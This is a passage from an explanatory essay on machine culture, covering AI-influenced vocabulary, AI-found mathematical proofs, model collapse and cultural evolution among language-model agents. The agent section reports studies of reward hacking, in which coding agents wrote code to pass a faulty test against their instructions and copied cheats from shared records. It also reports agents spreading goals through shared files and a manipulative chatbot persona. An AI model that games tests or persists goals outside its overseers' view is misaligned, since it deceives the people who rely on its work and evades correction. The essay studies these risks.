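- *The words may already have been gaining popularity.* The synthetic control allows for earlier trends, and the researchers found no similar shift when they tested an earlier date.
- *ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words.* The researchers cannot exclude this. The gap would then measure how much more the favoured words changed than the others did.

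The experiment tests cause more directly. Its 496 participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one word of a pair, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. Exposure to the chatbot's word raised its use by 36 percentage points, although only 15 participants had noticed anything about the vocabulary. The experiment took place in a single session, so it shows how the effect could begin but not how long it lasts.

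Outside the laboratory, the effect has already partly reversed. Use of "delve" fell below its old level after the media began to discuss it as a sign of AI. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid words that make them sound like a chatbot. Changes in OpenAI's models could also have contributed to the decline. When editing research abstracts, GPT-3.5 raised the odds of "delve" about 380-fold, whereas GPT-5 uses it less than people do.

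The effect also varies between words. In the first version of their paper, Yakura and colleagues found that the use of "underscore" and "groundbreaking", two other words ChatGPT uses often, had not clearly accelerated in academic talks. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, studied more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences. They found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both. Machine learning researchers probably use chatbots more than most people, so this result may not apply widely.

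The podcast data cannot show whether a speaker learned a word from ChatGPT or from a colleague. This hardly matters for cultural change, because a trait that passes from a machine to one person and then to others has entered human culture. The words also did not need to offer any real advantage to spread. Habits of speech can therefore spread under much weaker conditions than the three from the 2026 experiment, which apply to problem-solving strategies.

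### Using a discovery without learning the method

AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and people benefit from its predictions without learning how to make them. Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold, whereas AlphaGo did change how people think about Go. AlphaFold's predictions still count as culture under the 2023 paper's definition.

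AI's mathematical results in 2026 raise the same question for a field that aims partly to understand why things are true. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede recount how quickly these results came. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of solutions to other open questions.

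On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

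The proof clearly meets two of the three conditions. People had failed to find one for more than 160 years, and they can see that it succeeds without understanding it. But people have not yet learned the method. Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary mathematical language, and a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

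De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must give people insight, which these AI proofs do not. This is a disagreement about what "proof" should mean, since the theorem is proved either way. Their argument is more useful as a description of what has spread so far. Mathematicians can already use the result, including in the many theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but they can't yet use Claude's way of reaching it.

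Two weeks is very little time, and people seem to want to learn the method. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had already argued that his field should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for them. Alpöge expects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so a much shorter version may exist.

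Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee. Both were surprising, but Go players could try a new move in their next game, whereas mathematicians first have to extract an idea from millions of lines of code, and there may not be a single idea to extract. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. Zador adds that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, which could make it easier to learn because specialists may already know the ingredients. But if the proof succeeded mainly because of the length of the search, mathematicians may end up using the theorem much as biologists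 use AlphaFold's predictions.

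## What research did the paper call for, and what has come of it?

Brinkmann and colleagues ended by calling for research on measurement, societal decision-making, and the long-term dynamics of humans and machines. Many of the questions they raised are still open. Han and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, listed several of the same questions in 2026.

### Measuring the effect of machines

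Brinkmann and colleagues wanted to know how much cultural change is due to algorithms. Answering that requires estimating what would have happened without them, but no machine-free culture exists for comparison. The past is also a poor baseline, because people have always used tools that shaped their culture.

Ranking makes this harder because rankings and clicks affect each other. A feed puts an angry post at the top because users clicked on similar posts, and users click on it partly because it is at the top. A platform could separate these effects by showing some users posts in random order, and Han and colleagues suggest randomised tests of this kind. But such a test only measures how ranking affects readers, and even users with a random feed would be reading posts written to suit the ranking.

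*Technohybridism* defines the change in language attributable to machines as the difference between the language now in circulation and the language that would circulate if nobody had adopted anything from a machine. The synthetic control in the speech study estimates the latter for single words.

On this definition, the amount of machine-written text is a poor measure of its effect. *Technohybridism* cites estimates that language models processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and helped write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases by late that year. If the models suggested phrases that the writers would have used anyway, the language has not changed. But small effects can add up. If phrases from a model's fixed repertoire replaced 2% of the phrases in circulation each year, hardly anyone would notice in a single year, but after 35 years about half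 of all phrases would come from the model.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* argues that culture is becoming harder to predict even as tools for measuring it improve. Language models can serve as a record of a culture. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans used a model trained on texts from an earlier period to forecast what political partisans would argue in later crises. But people now also write with such models, which changes the culture that researchers use the models to measure. The article compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. The comparison is loose, because Heisenberg's limit applies to every instrument, whereas culture gets harder to predict because people use the models widely. A researcher could avoid this effect by studying a culture with a model that nobody else uses.

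### Too few models or too many?

The second part of the agenda starts from two opposite dangers. Market power and regulation might leave the world with a few large models, whose owners could push global culture towards their own preferences. Or models might become so personalised that each one confirms its user's opinions and people no longer share a picture of the world. Brinkmann and colleagues call this second danger a "Tower of Babel", after the biblical story in which God confuses the builders' languages. Both could happen at once, for example if one model gave everybody the same prose style while agreeing with each user about politics.

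Researchers call the first danger algorithmic monoculture. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) explains that people who rely on the same model make correlated decisions, including correlated mistakes. If every employer in a town uses the same hiring program, an applicant it wrongly rejects once will be rejected everywhere.

Model collapse could make models themselves more uniform. Suppose one text in a hundred contains a rare expression, and a developer trains a model on 100 texts. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on the first one's output, a lost expression cannot come back. Other rare features disappear in the same way, and after enough rounds only the most common ones remain. Brinkmann and colleagues add that models already tend to favour common categories, which speeds up the loss.

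If developers keep the human texts and add the machine-written ones, later models can still learn the rare expression. *Technohybridism* cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that this can prevent collapse. Training on machine-written text therefore does not always cause collapse, but it can when that text replaces human text. Keeping old texts does not stop new human writing from becoming narrower if people adopt the phrasing of chatbots, which can happen even if nobody trains another model.

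The broadest evidence on whether using AI narrows the range of people's ideas is a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. As *Doom Researching* (2026) reports, they found a small but statistically significant homogenising effect, which was stronger when the task restricted what kind of idea would fit. This can happen even when individuals benefit. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced stories that raters considered more creative, but the stories were also more alike because many writers received similar suggestions.

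This evidence may not generalise far. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) notes that one well-known dataset comes from a study of everyday tasks, such as thinking of gifts, that was designed to assess individual creativity rather than the diversity of a group's ideas. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most experiments have also left the person in charge with AI as an assistant, and few have varied the stage at which the person contributes. The same paper cites evidence that collections of machine-written texts add new content more slowly than human collections do, even when researchers adjust prompts or settings to encourage variety. Making the output more random would therefore probably not be enough to fix the problem.

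*Human diversity fuels collective creativity* (2026) studied people with different linguistic backgrounds and suggests dividing the work so that people think up ideas in their native language and AI refines them. Writers may not adopt this on their own, it explains, because getting ideas from AI is attractive to the average writer, while the loss of variety affects the group.

### Who decides which values a model carries?

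Brinkmann and colleagues listed three ways to give a model a community's values: choosing its training data, training it on human feedback, and training it on written rules. They said that researchers did not yet understand the advantages of each, and called for ways to check which values a model had acquired. Communities first have to settle on those values. The paper mentions voting on algorithmic policymakers and using language models to draft statements that people with different opinions can accept.

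One simple check is to ask a model questions in several languages. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college reports that models often give American or European examples, such as US holidays, even when users write in other languages. The models' descriptions of non-Western traditions also tend to be less detailed or more stereotyped. A model can therefore answer in a community's language without reflecting its culture. This check covers only a model's default answers, and a user who asks for local examples may get better ones.

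Sahoo proposes a much more formal system. Citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for cultural minorities, would set binding requirements for AI products, and outside auditors would check the cultural composition of training data. Regulators would also track an index of human influence, which is a weighted sum of four scores:

*I* = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity,

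where the weights add up to 1. Production, for example, is the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created. A weighted sum can hide a loss, because a fall in human production disappears from the total if another score rises enough. Sahoo deals with this by requiring a review whenever any single score falls too far within a year. The harder problem is filling in the scores. Someone has to know who made each work, and Brinkmann and colleagues had already warned that not every developer may watermark machine-made content.

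### People and algorithms over the long run

In the third part of the agenda, Brinkmann and colleagues expected most future culture to come from people and machines together, and asked whether the two would benefit each other or end up in an arms race. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) presents a simple model that addresses part of this question.

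Their simulation has 100 agents in a social network. Agents acquire traits one level at a time, so an agent can't have a level-five trait without a level-four one. Each agent has 1,000 units of effort. Inventing a trait takes 10 units, copying one from a neighbour takes 5, and getting one from an algorithm takes 1. About half of all inventions are worthless, and a few are worth around 50.

At each step, an agent consults the algorithm with probability *r*, and otherwise turns to the neighbour whose traits are worth the most in total. The algorithm has access to every existing trait and recommends the most valuable one at the agent's next level. An agent tries to invent something only if it finds nothing to copy.

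As *r* rises, agents reach higher levels but the population has fewer different traits. The average value of what agents know is always highest when they rely on both their neighbours and the algorithm. The best result came from very sparse networks, with an average of one neighbour per agent, when agents consulted the algorithm about 70% of the time.

The reason is that agents rarely invent when the algorithm nearly always has something to offer, so the best available trait is not very good. In one variation, agents copied a random neighbour instead of the most successful one. They did considerably worse without the algorithm but better when they used it a lot. Random neighbours often had nothing to teach, so agents invented more, and the algorithm spread the good inventions.

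This result depends heavily on the model's rule that successful copying replaces invention. In practice, people may well improve on what they learn from a search engine. Czaplicka and colleagues also note that their algorithm never invents anything, has no biases and does not change in response to users. The model therefore describes a recommender system better than it describes AlphaGo or the machines that discovered new strategies in the transmission experiments.

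### Culture among AI agents

Some of the most active research since 2023 has studied machines without humans, although the paper's agenda was about both. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explicitly applied the machine culture framework to groups of language models. Twelve agents, all copies of one model, each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its own units. Agents never met the same partner twice, but they could see how each partner had recently behaved.

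After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the rest and received the survivors' strategies as advice, and this continued for ten generations. The experiment so had variation, transmission and selection. Unlike the message-board study by Eichhorn and colleagues, it let strategies accumulate.

Under the same rules, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, groups of GPT-4o became less so in all five runs, and groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, and all three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

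Selection may not have been the main cause. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If this pattern is real, the models were changing the strategies in a consistent direction as they passed them on, as attraction theory would predict. Vallinder and Hughes say testing this would require comparing new agents against a fixed population.

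In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Writing code specifically to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

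When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may act as permission, or that agents may simply learn a working method from the record. Both explanations probably matter. Agents copied the same code far more often when it was labeled "accepted", which supports the first, but many also copied rejected code, which supports the second.

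Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. With one planted cheater, the share of agents cheating reached 30% after three further rounds, but only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. In the team experiments, the timing of the warning mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already listed it as accepted.

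Cheating spread easily from agent to agent, but it is less clear that it became a tradition, because it carried over poorly from one task to the next. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record). But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

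Other ideas may last longer. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and ideologies that agents persuade one another to adopt and write into shared files, so that they survive when the agents' working memory is cleared. These ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them.

Results also vary greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so no company's models reliably avoid copying cheats. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks. The attack on Hugging Face in July made the subject more urgent. In *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous*, Pillay (2026) reported that researchers now see cultures among AI systems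 as a new risk.

### Could people engineer the selection?

Brinkmann and colleagues end their agenda with a proposal about superhuman AI, which they say could threaten human existence. The proposal is based on multi-level selection, the idea that selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. A worker who shirks may do better than colleagues who don't, but a company full of shirkers will lose to its competitors. Companies, universities, cities and states already compete as groups, and in future they will include intelligent machines. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that engineering this competition could help ensure "human survival and agency in the long run".

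But selection favours whatever grows fastest, whether or not it is good for anyone. If companies run almost entirely by machines made up 1% of an industry and grew 10% faster each year than companies run by people, they would make up half the industry after about 48 years. A tax that cancelled their advantage would stop this, but only if some authority imposed it and companies could not move to a country without the tax. The proposal therefore needs someone who can set the criteria and enforce them, but Brinkmann and colleagues do not say who that would be or what the criteria should be.

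The agent experiments illustrate both needs on a small scale. Vaid's automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it rewarded cheating. Vaid recommends also requiring code to pass hidden tests, which would be a better criterion. In the donor game, the same criterion produced cooperation in some groups but not others, so even a well-chosen criterion may fail if the available variants are poor. Neither experiment made whole groups compete, which is what the proposal is about.

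The idea is still reasonable, because governments already shape competition between organisations through licences, liability and competition law. But this makes it a proposal for regulation, to which cultural evolution mainly adds a warning that the rules have to change which organisations succeed.

### The memetic capture argument

Sahoo's argument that AI could replace people in culture builds on Kulveit and colleagues' work on "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. Sahoo calls the cultural part "memetic capture". It happens when AI systems displace people from producing, selecting and contesting culture, so that culture no longer mainly serves human interests and people can't tell that it doesn't.

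The argument has two main steps. First, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out in the past, because the communities that kept them alive suffered. If machines can keep ideas going without healthy human communities, this protection weakens. Second, people notice when they lose a job or a vote, but culture shapes what they want, so someone whose tastes and values have changed may feel no loss and therefore have no reason to resist.

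Sahoo's example is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News articles and posts about it were likely to enter the training data of later models, and researchers found they could prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour. Yet people were involved at almost every stage, since users provoked the persona and journalists wrote about it.

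This points to the best reply to Sahoo, that machine output changes human culture only if people take it up. *Technohybridism* makes this a condition of its account, in which machine-generated text of any volume changes nothing unless people or institutions use it and keep using it. Farrell and colleagues likewise recommend studying AI through the history of earlier cultural technologies instead of worrying about superintelligent agents. Brinkmann and colleagues write that competition between humans and machines need not end with one side dominating, and that the two will often complement each other. People can also notice an influence and reject it, as some speakers seem to have done with "delve".

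The reply does not remove the worry, because people can take something up with very little choice. *The dynamics of cultural systems* notes that people do not control this automatic filtering, and nobody can adopt a phrase or idea that a recommender or chatbot never shows them. A word is also much easier to notice than a change in values. Sahoo is most concerned about people who use AI systems as companions, therapists and debating partners. These users still decide what to believe, but they have fewer conversations in which another person might disagree.
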